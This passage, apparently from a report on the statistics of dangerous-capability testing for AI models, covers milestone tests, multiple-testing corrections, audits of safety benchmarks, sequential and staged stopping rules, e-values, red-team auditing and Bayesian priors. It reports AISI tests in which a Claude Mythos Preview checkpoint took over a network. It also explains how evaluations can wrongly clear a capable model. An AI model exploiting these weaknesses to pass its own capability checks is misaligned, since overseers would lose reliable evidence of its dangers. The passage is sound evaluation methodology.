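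The gap widens as attackers get more attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a four-milestone task with a million attempts and a tolerated risk of 1 in 10,000. They calculate that evaluators need about 1,200 failures if every setback erases all progress and about 16 million if none does. Many cyberattacks look more like the second case, since an intruder who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails. An attack is closer to the first case if each failure alerts the defenders, who then change every password.

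The calculation assumes that an agent's chance of passing each milestone never exceeds the chance the evaluators measured there, whatever happened earlier in the attack. A single missing skill can make this assumption false. In any given attack, an agent might either find a useful approach and pass every milestone or fail them all. Passing the first milestone would then guarantee passing the rest, and multiplying the four probabilities would badly understate the danger. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work in reliability engineering by Bishop and Povyakalo showing that, if dependence of any kind is possible, testing the parts gives no advantage over testing the whole. The forty failures would then support a limit of about 9 per cent but no lower.

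There is some evidence that this matters in practice. Højmark and colleagues (2024) reported that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task. The agent may also find a route that skips a milestone. Milestone tests help show where a model gets stuck, but a developer who quotes 1 in 16,600 should state these assumptions in the same sentence.

### Several capabilities and several models

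A release decision usually covers more than one capability. Suppose a developer tests a model for five capabilities, each at level α, and will claim that it lacks all of them only if it passes every test. The claim is false if the model has even one of the capabilities. In that case, the model would pass the test for that capability with probability at most α, and requiring it to pass the other four tests as well can't raise the probability of a false claim. The joint claim therefore needs no correction for multiple testing.

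A harmless model is less likely to pass all five tests than any one of them, though. If its true success rate is 1 per cent on each capability, the threshold is 5 per cent and the results are independent, it has only a 5 per cent chance of passing all five under the zero-success plan. That chance rises to 50 per cent if each test allows up to two successes in 124 attempts, and to 83 per cent if each allows up to four in 181, which takes 905 attempts in total. A developer who wants a realistic chance of passing all five therefore needs a much higher chance of passing each test than would be enough for a single test.

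When evaluators make a separate claim about each capability, they need to limit the chance of any false clearance, because each one does its own harm. A health ministry may rely only on the biology result and a bank only on the cyber result. If the model is exactly at the threshold on all five capabilities, five independent tests at 5 per cent give a 23 per cent chance of at least one false clearance. The Bonferroni correction restores the 5 per cent limit by dividing α by the number of tests, which here gives 1 per cent each. If the threshold is a 5 per cent success rate, this raises the number of failures needed per capability from 59 to 90, and a model with a true success rate of 1 per cent has only a 40 per cent chance of passing each test.

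Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide Bonferroni corrections and less strict ones based on Simes's method. This method uses each test's p-value, the probability of seeing so few successes if the success rate were exactly p0. Evaluators compare the smallest of the five p-values with α/5, the next smallest with 2α/5, and so on up to α for the largest. If any p-value is at or below its limit, evaluators can conclude that the model lacks at least one of the capabilities, but not which one.

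Hochberg's procedure, which builds on the result by Simes, does identify the capabilities on which a model can be cleared. Evaluators start with the largest p-value. If it is no greater than α, they clear the model on all five capabilities. Otherwise they compare the next largest with α/2, then α/3, and so on, until one is within its limit, and they clear the model on that capability and on every capability with a smaller p-value. If a model fails all 59 attempts on each capability, every p-value is 4.8 per cent, so Hochberg's procedure clears it on all five and Bonferroni on none. But a single success on one capability would prevent every clearance under Hochberg's procedure, because the remaining p-values would have to meet a limit of 2.5 per cent. Bonferroni also works however the tests are related, whereas the Simes and Hochberg methods require independent results or certain kinds of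 positive dependence. A developer who expects one doubtful result is safer with Bonferroni and more attempts.

Whichever correction evaluators choose, they must count every capability they tested. Colombi and colleagues give a version of the rule of three for M categories, in which the bound is ln(M/α)/n. For twenty capabilities at α = 5 per cent, the bound rises from about 3/n to about 6/n. M should stay at twenty even if the model succeeds at least once on fifteen of them. Colombi and colleagues warn that the bound loses its stated confidence if evaluators set M to five, counting only the capabilities with no successes. The evaluators would be picking those five because of their results, and some may have had no successes by luck.

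The same problem arises over time. If a developer releases ten capable models in succession and each has a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly cleared, the chance of at least one false clearance is 40 per cent. This is close to the worst case, since it assumes that every model's success rate is at the threshold. With a threshold of 5 per cent, a model with a 10 per cent success rate passes the 59-failure test only 0.2 per cent of the time. To hold the overall risk across ten releases to 5 per cent in the worst case, the developer would limit the risk for each model to 0.5 per cent, which takes 104 failures instead of 59. The 45 extra attempts per model seem a small burden when the developer could not withdraw a model after a mistake.

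### What audits of published evaluations found

Two audits have examined whether published evaluations are large enough to support the claims based on them. In one, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi judged several widely cited negative findings underpowered. Their abstract doesn't name the studies. The verdict depends heavily on the thresholds they inferred from policy claims, because 59 attempts that all fail are enough to rule out a 5 per cent success rate, but ruling out 0.1 per cent takes about fifty times as many.

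Kaur audited eight widely used test suites, mostly sets of prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a model. These suites largely measure whether a model will produce harmful text, not whether it has a dangerous capability, but the sample-size arithmetic is the same. Kaur used only the number of prompts from each suite and applied the same rates of harmful output, taken from published estimates, to all of them.

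Kaur first tested whether the suites could show that one model is safer than another, simulating 8,000 pairs of results for each case and running a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. When one model gave harmful answers to 1 per cent of prompts and the other to 0.5 per cent, the chance of detecting the difference ranged from 14.9 per cent with the smallest suite, XSTest (250 prompts), to 59.3 per cent with the largest, SafetyBench (2,100). It was 18.7 per cent with HarmBench (400) and 22.6 per cent with AdvBench (520), two of the best-known suites. An 80 per cent chance would require about 3,679 prompts for each model.

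The suites did much better when Kaur asked whether they could put a limit on one model's rate of harmful answers. Seven of the eight have more than the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1 per cent rate. If a model gives no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate is 0.57 per cent. None of the eight is large enough to rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent. A model with that rate would give no harmful answers on AdvBench 59 per cent of the time.

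Comparing two models is harder because both rates are uncertain. On AdvBench's 520 prompts, a model with a 1 per cent rate gives about five harmful answers on average and one with half that rate gives two or three, a difference that chance could easily produce. The same problem arises at higher rates on AISI's range, where a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the earlier one in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.37. The success rate may well have doubled, but these twenty attempts are too few to show it. They do show that both checkpoints can take over the network, which matters more for safety.

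The 299-prompt standard makes the suites look more adequate than they are, however. It applies only if the model gives no harmful answers, and a model with a true rate of 0.5 per cent, half the threshold, would meet that condition only 22 per cent of the time. To clear such a model about 80 per cent of the time, evaluators would need roughly 1,940 prompts and would have to allow up to twelve harmful answers. That is still far fewer than the 7,358 prompts, across two models, that the comparison requires, but many more than the 299 used to count Kaur's seven passes out of eight.

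The two ends of Kaur's power range come from suites that don't try to elicit harm. XSTest's 250 harmless prompts test whether a model refuses too readily, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur acknowledges the mixture and defends it by arguing that people cite all eight suites to support the same kind of decision. The calculations also treat prompts as independent, which overstates the power of suites built from many variations on a few templates.

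Outsiders can seldom run these calculations on a developer's own tests, because developers rarely report both the number of attempts and the number of successes. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by developers of leading models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one result reported with exact figures for both on a yes-or-no measure of harm.

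## Testing in stages and stopping early

Evaluators who plan a fixed number of attempts must make all of them, even when the answer seems obvious halfway through. Medical researchers have long planned *interim looks*, checks of the results before all the data are in, so that they can end a trial early. Evaluators can do the same, which is especially useful when attempts take hours and millions of tokens. But they can't simply copy the usual drug-trial rule of stopping when the drug keeps failing, because in a capability test the developer hopes to see failures.

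### What a drug trial does at an interim look

A phase II cancer trial asks whether a new drug shrinks enough patients' tumours to deserve a larger trial. Simon (1989) published one of the most widely used designs for such trials in *Optimal Two-Stage Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials*. Suppose a drug is not worth pursuing if 5 per cent of patients respond to it, but is well worth pursuing if 25 per cent do. The researchers treat nine patients. If none responds, they stop the trial and drop the drug. Otherwise they treat eight more, and they recommend the drug only if at least three of the 17 respond.

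Qin, Wu and colleagues (2020) give this design's exact error rates in *Optimal, minimax and admissible two-stage design for phase II oncology clinical trials*. A drug with a 5 per cent response rate goes forward 4.7 per cent of the time, and one with a 25 per cent response rate fails to go forward about 19 per cent of the time. The binomial formula gives the design's other probabilities, including those for a drug with a response rate between these two.

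| True response rate | Trial stops after nine patients | Researchers drop the drug at either stage | Average number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | 95% | 12.0 |
| 10% | 39% | 78% | 13.9 |
| 25% | 8% | 19% | 16.4 |

Simon used a computer to search through the possible stage sizes and cut-offs. Among the designs that met both error limits, he chose the one that treated the fewest patients on average when the drug was poor, because the ethical reason to stop early is to spare patients an inactive drug. He didn't allow an early stop for success, since researchers usually want to see more patients on a drug that works. He used only two stages because a tumour can take weeks or months to respond, and hospitals dislike suspending recruitment while they wait.

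Stopping a study early because the result researchers seek has become unlikely is called *futility stopping*. In a drug trial it can't raise the chance of promoting a worthless drug, the error regulators most want to avoid, because every trial that stops at nine patients ends without a recommendation. It lowers that chance slightly. A drug with a 5 per cent response rate goes forward 4.7 per cent of the time, compared with 5.03 per cent if the researchers always treated 17 patients. But futility stopping also raises the chance of missing a good drug, from 16 to 19 per cent for one with a 25 per cent response rate.

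### The same rule in a capability test

The same rule, applied to a model's attempts to break into a network, would stop the test if the first nine attempts failed. In the drug trial, stopping meant dropping the drug, but in a capability test people will read it as clearance. The 19 per cent chance of missing a good drug therefore becomes a 19 per cent chance of clearing a model that breaks in on a quarter of its attempts.

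The design is even more likely to clear models with lower success rates. A model with a 10 per cent success rate fails all of the first nine attempts 39 per cent of the time, and the full design clears it 78 per cent of the time. Simon's design allows this because it limits errors only at success rates of 5 and 25 per cent. Evaluators who set the threshold at 5 per cent need a limit on false clearance at every success rate from 5 per cent upwards.

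Stopping after a run of failures can be valid. Simon describes an older design by Gehan that treats 14 patients first and stops if none responds, because a drug with a response rate of 20 per cent or more would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. Fourteen failures are therefore enough to clear a model against a threshold of 20 per cent. Nine failures are enough only for a threshold of about 28 per cent or higher, so evaluators who stop at nine can claim very little.

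Developers already test in stages. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy under which in-depth evaluations follow only if preliminary ones "cannot rule out" a hazardous capability. The policy mentions fine-tuning, better prompts and tools for the in-depth stage. Suppose that a model breaks into a system in 5 per cent of attempts without this help and 25 per cent with it. There is a 36 per cent chance that twenty preliminary attempts would all fail. If the developer took that as ruling out the capability, it would never run the in-depth evaluation that could reveal the danger.

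A preliminary stage is more defensible if its tasks are much easier than the dangerous ones. It still needs its own threshold rate and number of attempts, because the whole procedure is at least as likely to clear a model by mistake as the first stage alone. The quoted policy gives no error rate for either stage. There also seems to be no published protocol that adapts phased drug trials to capability evaluation and reports simulated error rates. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose the nearest equivalent, a sequential test in which results are analyzed as they arrive instead of in phases.

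### Reversing the hypotheses

Some medical trials do order their hypotheses the way a capability test needs. *Interpreting a Bayesian phase II futility clinical trial* discusses phase II futility trials, in which researchers start by assuming that the new treatment is as good as they hoped. If they reject that assumption, they conclude that a larger trial would be futile. Otherwise, they conclude only that the data "do not rule out" superiority.

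With the hypotheses in this order, futility means that the model can no longer be cleared. For a threshold of 5 per cent, one plan clears a model that succeeds in at most two of 124 attempts. A third success rules out clearance, so evaluators can stop there. A model with a 10 per cent success rate reaches its third success after 30 attempts on average, which saves 94 attempts. Stopping early does not change the false-clearance risk, because the evaluators would have refused clearance at the end anyway.

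Baas, ter Schure and van Rosmalen (2026) give a medical example in *Adaptive Clinical Trials Based on Design-Optimal E-Values with Automatic Curtailment*. If a trial needs 20 good outcomes among 50 patients and has only nine after 40, even ten more good outcomes would leave it one short. But stopping only when the verdict is certain saves almost no attempts when the model is harmless. In the 124-attempt plan, if a model fails every attempt, its clearance is certain only after 122 failures.

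Evaluators can also stop when clearance is still possible but unlikely. Suppose they add a check after 40 attempts and stop if the model has already succeeded twice. To be cleared, the model would have to fail all 84 remaining attempts. A model with a 1 per cent success rate would do so 43 per cent of the time, and one at the 5 per cent threshold about 1 per cent of the time. The extra check lowers the chance of clearing the 1 per cent model from 87 to 85 per cent and the risk of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold from 5.0 to 4.6 per cent. For a model with a 10 per cent success rate, it raises the chance of stopping by the fortieth attempt from 78 to 92 per cent. The check seems worth adding when each attempt is expensive.

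Early looks can mislead when effects take time to appear. Salsbury, Oakley and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions*, warn that researchers may abandon an immunotherapy too early because its benefit may appear only after a delay. They recommend timing the looks so that enough patients have passed the likely delay. A capability test can have a similar delay if the team needs fifty attempts to find the right prompt. Stopping for futility under the reversed hypotheses can't then cause a false clearance, but stopping early to clear the model can. Evaluators should settle the prompt and tools before the first attempt that counts.

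A staged test needs three possible endings:

- *Cleared*: the data overturn the assumption that the success rate is at or above the threshold.
- *Capability shown*: the data establish that the success rate is above the threshold, or one success reveals a method that others can reuse.
- *Unresolved*: the evaluators run out of attempts, or stop for futility, without establishing either.

If evaluators make all 124 attempts, they clear the model if it succeeds at most twice. Eleven or more successes show that the success rate is above 5 per cent, because a model with a rate of exactly 5 per cent would succeed that often less than 5 per cent of the time. Three to ten successes leave the result unresolved, unless one of them reveals a reusable method.

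| True success rate | Cleared | Unresolved | Capability shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 55% | 45% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 29% | 71% |

A model near the threshold will usually be unresolved. It would be a mistake to describe that as finding no evidence of danger, as a developer will be tempted to do, because the table shows that a model with twice the threshold rate ends up unresolved 29 per cent of the time. Evaluators who stop at the third success save attempts but lose most of their chance to distinguish "unresolved" from "capability shown". That distinction may not matter to a developer who is ready to add safeguards in either case, but it probably matters to a government that wants to know how much danger it faces.

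Drug trials can also stop early when the results are good. In a variant by Fleming, which Qin and colleagues compare with Simon's design, the trial also ends if at least three of the first nine patients respond. This reduces the average number of patients from 16.4 to 13.2 for a drug with a 25 per cent response rate, but only from 12.0 to 11.9 for a poor drug. A capability test could similarly include a planned early stop for "capability shown", which would let the developer start guarding against the danger sooner.

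### Why unplanned looks mislead

The earlier switch from the 59-failure plan to the one-success plan raised the false-clearance risk from 4.8 to 7.5 per cent. The extra risk comes from the chance that a model at the threshold succeeds exactly once in its first 59 attempts, which happens 15 per cent of the time, and then fails all of the next 34, which happens in about one in six of those cases.

If the evaluators were willing to extend the test again, to 124 attempts allowing two successes and then to 153 allowing three, the risk would rise to 9.3 and then 10.6 per cent. With unlimited extensions, it would approach 100 per cent. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks an ordinary p-value after every observation is guaranteed to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

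A team can bias a test without being dishonest. If a model succeeds once, at attempt 50, a manager may reasonably ask whether it was a fluke, and the team makes some more attempts. Nobody asks for more attempts after a clean run, so the extra testing can only increase a dangerous model's chance of passing.

A written stopping rule prevents this, and software can now check one before testing starts. *StatClaim* (Manathunga, 2026) describes a programming language for study plans that can produce machine-checked proofs of a plan's error rates. In a test, the program proved that all 102 designs in Simon's tables meet their stated limits. If a researcher replaces a plan's fixed number of observations with an unspecified stopping rule, the program no longer certifies the error rate. This means that the claimed rate is unjustified, not necessarily that it is too high. A developer could publish a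 plan written in this language before testing a model so that outsiders could check it, but they would still have to trust that the developer followed it.

### Spending the accepted risk

Evaluators who want to look at the results several times can divide the accepted risk of false clearance among those looks in advance. Statisticians call this *error spending*, or alpha spending. In the simplest version, which StatClaim can check, each look gets a share of the risk, and the shares add up to no more than the total. With two looks, each given a risk of 2.5 per cent, and a success-rate threshold of 5 per cent, evaluators would clear a model that fails all of its first 72 attempts, or one that succeeds only once in 110.

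This rule is stricter than it needs to be. Its actual false-clearance risk is 3.8 per cent, because adding the two shares of risk counts some cases twice. A model that fails 72 times in a row would often have passed the second look as well. An exact calculation lowers the requirement to no successes in 68 attempts or one in 102, with a total risk just under 5 per cent. The unplanned version cleared models at 59 and 93 attempts, so planning for the second look requires nine more attempts at each stage.

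The second look is worth having because it reduces the average number of attempts with little change in the pass rate. A fixed plan that allows one success in 93 attempts clears a model with a 1 per cent success rate 76 per cent of the time, and the two-look plan does so 75 per cent of the time. If evaluators stop either study at the second success, the fixed plan uses 85 attempts on average and the two-look plan uses 74.

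Large drug trials often allot very little of the risk to early looks, so that the final analysis is almost the same as it would be without them. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) gives the example of O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, which can require a result four standard errors from the null hypothesis at the first look. It objects that such strict limits delay stopping even when the evidence favours one treatment. They would be useless in the two-look study above, which takes at most 102 attempts. Chance alone produces a result that extreme about once in 30,000 times, so clearing a model at a 5 per cent threshold at the first look would take 202 straight failures. A small capability test should spread its risk more evenly across the looks.

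### The sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, published in 1945, lets evaluators look after every attempt. They choose two success rates to compare, here the threshold of 5 per cent and a harmless rate of 1 per cent. They then keep a running score, which is the logarithm of how many times better the harmless rate predicts the results so far. The score starts at zero and changes after each attempt:

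- failure: add ln(0.99 / 0.95) = 0.041
- success: add ln(0.01 / 0.05) = −1.609

The evaluators clear the model when the score reaches ln 20 (about 2.996), which means the results are twenty times as likely under the harmless rate as under the threshold rate. A model with a success rate of 5 per cent or more has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching that score, however long the test runs.

A model that never succeeds reaches the limit after 73 attempts. Each success adds about 39 to the number of failures required, so a model with one success needs 113 attempts and a model with two needs 153. The zero-success plan would have cleared a model with no successes after 59 attempts. This rule requires 14 more because it lets evaluators look at every result and still clear a model that has succeeded once or twice.

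In practice, evaluators need to limit the number of attempts. Suppose they make at most 153 and stop earlier if the model succeeds a third time. The table compares this rule with the fixed plan that allows two successes in 124 attempts, which also stops at the third success.

| True success rate | Fixed plan clears | Average attempts | Sequential plan clears | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
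| 0.5% | 98% | 123 | 97% | 88 |
| 1% | 87% | 119 | 84% | 96 |
| 2% | 55% | 104 | 49% | 95 |
| 5% | 5.0% | 59 | 4.1% | 58 |
| 10% | 0.02% | 30 | 0.05% | 30 |

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their version of the test needs up to 40 per cent fewer attempts on average, with the same guarantees, when the capability is absent. The saving depends on how rarely the model succeeds and on which fixed plan is used for comparison. In this example, testing takes 19 per cent fewer attempts for a model with a 1 per cent success rate and 29 per cent fewer for one with a 0.5 per cent rate. For a model that never succeeds, it takes 73 attempts instead of 124, a saving of 41 per cent, though there would be no saving compared with the 59-attempt plan. A 40 per cent saving is therefore plausible but close to the best case.

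The choice of harmless rate also matters. When the test compares 5 per cent with 1 per cent, a model with a true success rate of about 2.5 per cent gains as much from its failures, on average, as it loses from its successes. Its score does not tend to rise, even though its rate is half the threshold. Without a budget, the test could run for a very long time, and a budget will often run out before the test reaches a result. Evaluators who expect rates of around 2 per cent should use 2 per cent as the harmless rate and accept a slower test.

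The saving also depends on how a team runs the attempts. If it launches fifty in parallel, it can't save any of them by stopping at the tenth. Simon noted that two stages often capture much of what a fully sequential design would save. A few large batches, with a planned check of the results after each, may therefore be a sensible compromise.

The first batch should be varied, though. Simon warns against a very small first stage when patients differ greatly, because those who enter early may not be typical. He also gives a design for the rates of 5 and 25 per cent with a first stage of 12 patients instead of nine. Similarly, nine attempts at the same network are a poor sample of networks. Attempts that resemble each other also make every stopping rule in this section look safer than it is.

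### E-values and the betting argument

The 1 in 20 guarantee comes from an argument about gambling, which Baas and colleagues explain for drug trials with yes-or-no outcomes. In the version for a capability test, a gambler starts with £1 and bets on failures against someone who claims that the model succeeds at least 5 per cent of the time. The odds are fair if the rate is exactly 5 per cent, so £1 staked on a failure returns £1/0.95, or about £1.05, and a success loses the stake. If the claim is true, no way of betting makes money on average, and the chance that the gambler ever turns £1 into £20 is at most 1 in 20 (Ville's inequality). If the gambler does reach £20, the evaluators have good reason to reject the claim and clear the model.

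The gambler's money at any moment is an *e-value*, a measure of evidence whose average is no more than 1 if the claim under test is true. The plans above correspond to different ways of betting:

- A gambler who stakes everything each time passes £20 after 59 failures but loses it all at the first success. This is the zero-success plan.
- A gambler who stakes 80 per cent each time gains 4.2 per cent on each failure and keeps a fifth of the money after a success. This is the sequential probability ratio test for 5 against 1 per cent.

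The betting interpretation also covers stopping for futility. Baas and colleagues observe that once the e-value is zero, the study can no longer reach its goal, because a gambler with no money can't place another bet.

E-values are useful mainly because studies rarely go to plan. The gambler can change the stake between attempts, provided they place each bet before its result is known, and can stop at any time. Evaluators can therefore add or cancel a look at the data, stop when money or time runs out, or continue past the planned maximum if the budget grows. They can also multiply e-values from independent tests of the same model. Suppose a developer records 34 straight failures and a government institute records another 40 on the same checkpoint, tasks and set-up. The 80 per cent gambler has £4.06 after the first test and multiplies it by 5.21 in the second, ending with about £21. That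 is enough to clear the model, although neither test could have done so alone.

This freedom reduces a test's power for a given maximum sample size. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, simulated tests of an average. A fixed-size test detected a real effect 90 per cent of the time, while a typical e-value method detected it only 44 per cent of the time. They say such methods often need almost twice the maximum sample size to reach the same power. The loss is smaller in the capability example. If evaluators can make no more than 124 attempts, the sequential probability ratio test has a 72 per cent chance of clearing a model whose success rate is 1 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the fixed plan.

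Holmes and Walker propose keeping the fixed-size test but predicting its result before it ends. At each step, evaluators would assume that the model is at the threshold and calculate the chance that the completed test would still clear it. They would stop once this chance passed a limit calibrated by simulation. In Holmes and Walker's examples, the method needed at most about 2 per cent more observations than the fixed test to match its power, and used 20 to 25 per cent fewer on average when there was a real effect. It seems less useful for a test that depends on rare successes. If the model never succeeds in the 124-attempt plan, the predicted chance of clearing it reaches 95 per cent only after 108 attempts, whereas the sequential probability ratio test clears it after 73.

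Baas and colleagues instead use a computer to choose the stakes for the number of patients the trial can afford, because the best stake depends on how many bets remain. They calculate that these e-value designs are competitive with standard ones for small trials with yes-or-no outcomes. Such trials are closer to capability tests than Holmes and Walker's example is, so evaluators needn't assume that flexibility will halve their power. If evaluators have a firm budget and expect to follow the plan, a two-look design is simpler and nearly as good.

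### Letting the tester choose the tasks

Red teams usually have more freedom than any of these rules allow. They follow up whatever looks promising, drop what doesn't, and stop when they run out of ideas. Zhou and colleagues ask what such a search can prove about reliability, where the aim is to find a *failure mode*, a sizeable group of cases in which an AI system performs below a target. Searching for a kind of task at which a model is dangerously good is a problem with the same structure.

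The auditor tests two opposing hypotheses at once. The first is that the system has no failure mode, and the second is that the auditor's way of searching will find one within a stated budget. Rejecting the first means the system is flawed, and rejecting the second means it has passed this particular audit. If the auditor can reject neither, the result is inconclusive. Each hypothesis has its own e-value, which must reach 20 to reject that hypothesis with a 5 per cent risk of error. The auditor doesn't need to divide this risk between the hypotheses, because at most one of them is true.

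An auditor can declare a flaw at any time, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can give a useful pass before the budget is spent. Until then, the chance of passing a sound system can be no higher than the accepted risk of passing a flawed one. This is because an auditor who is still learning might find the flaw with the next idea, even if all earlier ones failed. In their procedure, the evidence for a pass starts to count only once the budget has run out.

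Zhou and colleagues first tried their methods on simulated systems that answered hard science questions, running each method 100 times in each setting. Some of the systems had a planted weakness in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could prove it in as few as 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who learned from earlier answers found it much more often than those who followed a sampling scheme fixed in advance. The fixed schemes often passed flawed systems. Those passes were mathematically correct, because a pass meant only that this search would not find the flaw, but a reader could easily think it meant the system was sound.

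The second experiment used a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88 per cent of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across 28 categories. The target was 83 per cent. An auditor who saw only the text of the queries learned to concentrate on the weak categories and needed fewer notes than most of the alternatives to show that the system missed the target.

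The figure of about 20 observations therefore applies to a good auditor finding a flaw, and not to establishing that there is none. In the simulations, better auditors needed substantially more observations than weaker ones to pass a sound system. A pass supports a claim about the whole system only if the auditor's method would eventually find any flaw that exists. Zhou and colleagues can prove this for some automated search methods, but not for a human red team. A red team that wants its failed attacks to count towards clearing a system should therefore state in advance how long it will search. Once it has found its best method of attack, it should run a separate series of attempts without changing that method.

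## Bayesian criteria for evidence of absence

A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts has a 4.8 per cent chance of failing 59 times in a row. The probability that a model with 59 straight failures is dangerous is a different quantity, because it also depends on how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test. Fifty-nine failures are therefore less reassuring from the successor to a model that routinely takes over networks than from a much weaker model.

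In a Bayesian analysis, evaluators first write down a *prior*, a probability distribution over the success rates that the model might have. They then reweight each rate by how probable the test results would be at that rate. This gives the *posterior*, the distribution that combines the prior with the data.

### The probability that the rate is below the threshold

Evaluators can clear a model once the posterior probability that p is below p0 reaches a set level, such as 95 per cent. If they start with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, the probability after n straight failures is

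P(p < p0) = 1 − (1 − p0)ⁿ⁺¹

With the threshold p0 at 5 per cent, twenty attempts that all fail give a 66 per cent probability that the model is below the threshold, and 58 give just over 95 per cent. The ordinary test needs 59. Plans that allow one, two or three successes need 92, 123 and 152 attempts, again one fewer than the ordinary test. Although the sample sizes are almost the same here, only the Bayesian method gives a probability that this particular model is below the threshold.

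The uniform prior gives a rate below 5 per cent only a 5 per cent probability before testing, so the odds start at 19 to 1 against clearance. That suits a test in which the developer has to prove that the capability is absent. But the uniform prior is only one of several that statisticians call non-informative. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (Lee, 2023) lists three for yes-or-no outcomes, all from the beta family. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior acts roughly like a record of *a* earlier successes and *b* earlier failures. The three priors lead to very different tests when p0 is 5 per cent.

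| Prior | Probability of a rate below 5% before testing | Straight failures needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior | 5% | 58 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 14% | 38 |
| Beta(0.001, 0.001) | 50% | 1 |

The last prior puts almost all its weight on success rates near 0 or 100 per cent. After one failed attempt, nearly all the weight is on rates close to zero. A developer could therefore clear its model after a single attempt and truthfully say that it had used a recognised non-informative prior.

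Less extreme priors can also mislead. Suppose the evaluators give even odds to a success rate below 5 per cent and a rate of 5 per cent or more, and spread the probability evenly within each range. Thirteen failures in a row then raise the probability that the rate is below 5 per cent to 95 per cent. But a model with a success rate of exactly 5 per cent fails thirteen times in a row 51 per cent of the time. Thirteen failures meet the criterion because most of the probability assigned to "dangerous" is on rates such as 40 or 70 per cent, which thirteen failures easily rule out. The criterion therefore does badly if dangerous models tend to have success rates at or just above 5 per cent.

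### A Bayes factor for "never succeeds"

The second criterion uses a *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* (Pawel and Held, 2026) cites a common convention in which a factor of 3 counts as "substantial" evidence and 10 as "strong". The factor doesn't depend on the prior odds, so readers who disagree about how likely the model was to be dangerous before testing can each apply it to their own odds.

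Take "the model never succeeds" as one hypothesis and "the model succeeds at some rate" as the other. If the model never succeeds, a run of failures is certain. If it succeeds at some rate, the chance of the run depends on the rate, so the evaluators have to say which rates they mean and how likely each one is. When every rate from 0 up to a limit u is equally likely, the average chance of n failures is

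[1 − (1 − u)ⁿ⁺¹] / [u · (n + 1)]

and the Bayes factor for "never" is 1 divided by this. The same 59 failures can then be overwhelming evidence or almost none.

| What "present" means | Bayes factor for "never succeeds" | Probability of "never", from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Any rate from 5% to 100% | 1,237 | 99.9% |
| Any rate from 0 to 100% | 60 | 98% |
| A rate of exactly 5% | 21 | 95% |
| Any rate from 0 to 10% | 6 | 86% |
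| Any rate from 0 to 1% | 1.3 | 57% |

A run of failures is stronger evidence against a capability when "present" is defined to include high success rates, because those rates would probably have produced an early success. The average chance of 59 straight failures is 1 in 60 if "present" means any rate from 0 to 100 per cent, but 1 in 6 if it means any rate from 0 to 10 per cent, since 59 failures are unsurprising at many of those lower rates. Reaching a Bayes factor of 10 takes 9 failures if the rate could be anything up to 100 per cent, 99 if the limit is 10 per cent, and 999 if it is 1 per cent. Nine failures would count as strong evidence of absence by the usual convention, though they can't exclude a success rate of 28 per cent.

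In a drug trial, this dependence tends to discourage exaggeration. Pawel and Held explain that the expected evidence for a treatment is greatest when the assumed effect matches the real one, so a company that assumes too large an effect weakens its case on average. In a capability test, the developer has the opposite incentive, because it wants evidence for "never" and gets more of it by defining "present" as a very high success rate. Outsiders should therefore be suspicious of a definition that puts most of its weight on high rates. Setting "present" at exactly p0 removes the problem, because any higher rate would make the same failures count as stronger evidence of absence, and any lower rate isn't dangerous by the evaluators' own standard.

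"Never" is also a stronger claim than a clearance needs. To show only that p is below p0, evaluators can compare "below 5 per cent" with "5 per cent or above". If the rates are spread evenly within each range, 59 failures give a Bayes factor of 393. A uniform prior sets the starting odds at 19 to 1 against "below 5 per cent", so the posterior probability is again 95 per cent. Once the starting odds are fixed, a threshold for the Bayes factor is equivalent to a threshold for the posterior probability, and the choice of starting odds matters as much as the choice of criterion.

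### Where the prior comes from

In medicine, priors often come from earlier trials. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, gives the example of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections. Its final trial formally incorporated data from an earlier, smaller trial, and the FDA approved it in 2022. The FDA has also accepted evidence from adults in supporting analyses of two diabetes drugs for children. Its reviewers judged the adult data relevant because the disease is similar in adults and children, although it progresses differently in children.

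Evaluators of AI models have similar sources: results from earlier models, the same model's results on related tasks, and the trend in capabilities. Results from earlier models are the most convenient because they already exist, but they are less relevant to a new model than the first Rebyota trial was to the second. Rebyota was the same product in both trials, while developers build new models to do things that earlier ones couldn't.

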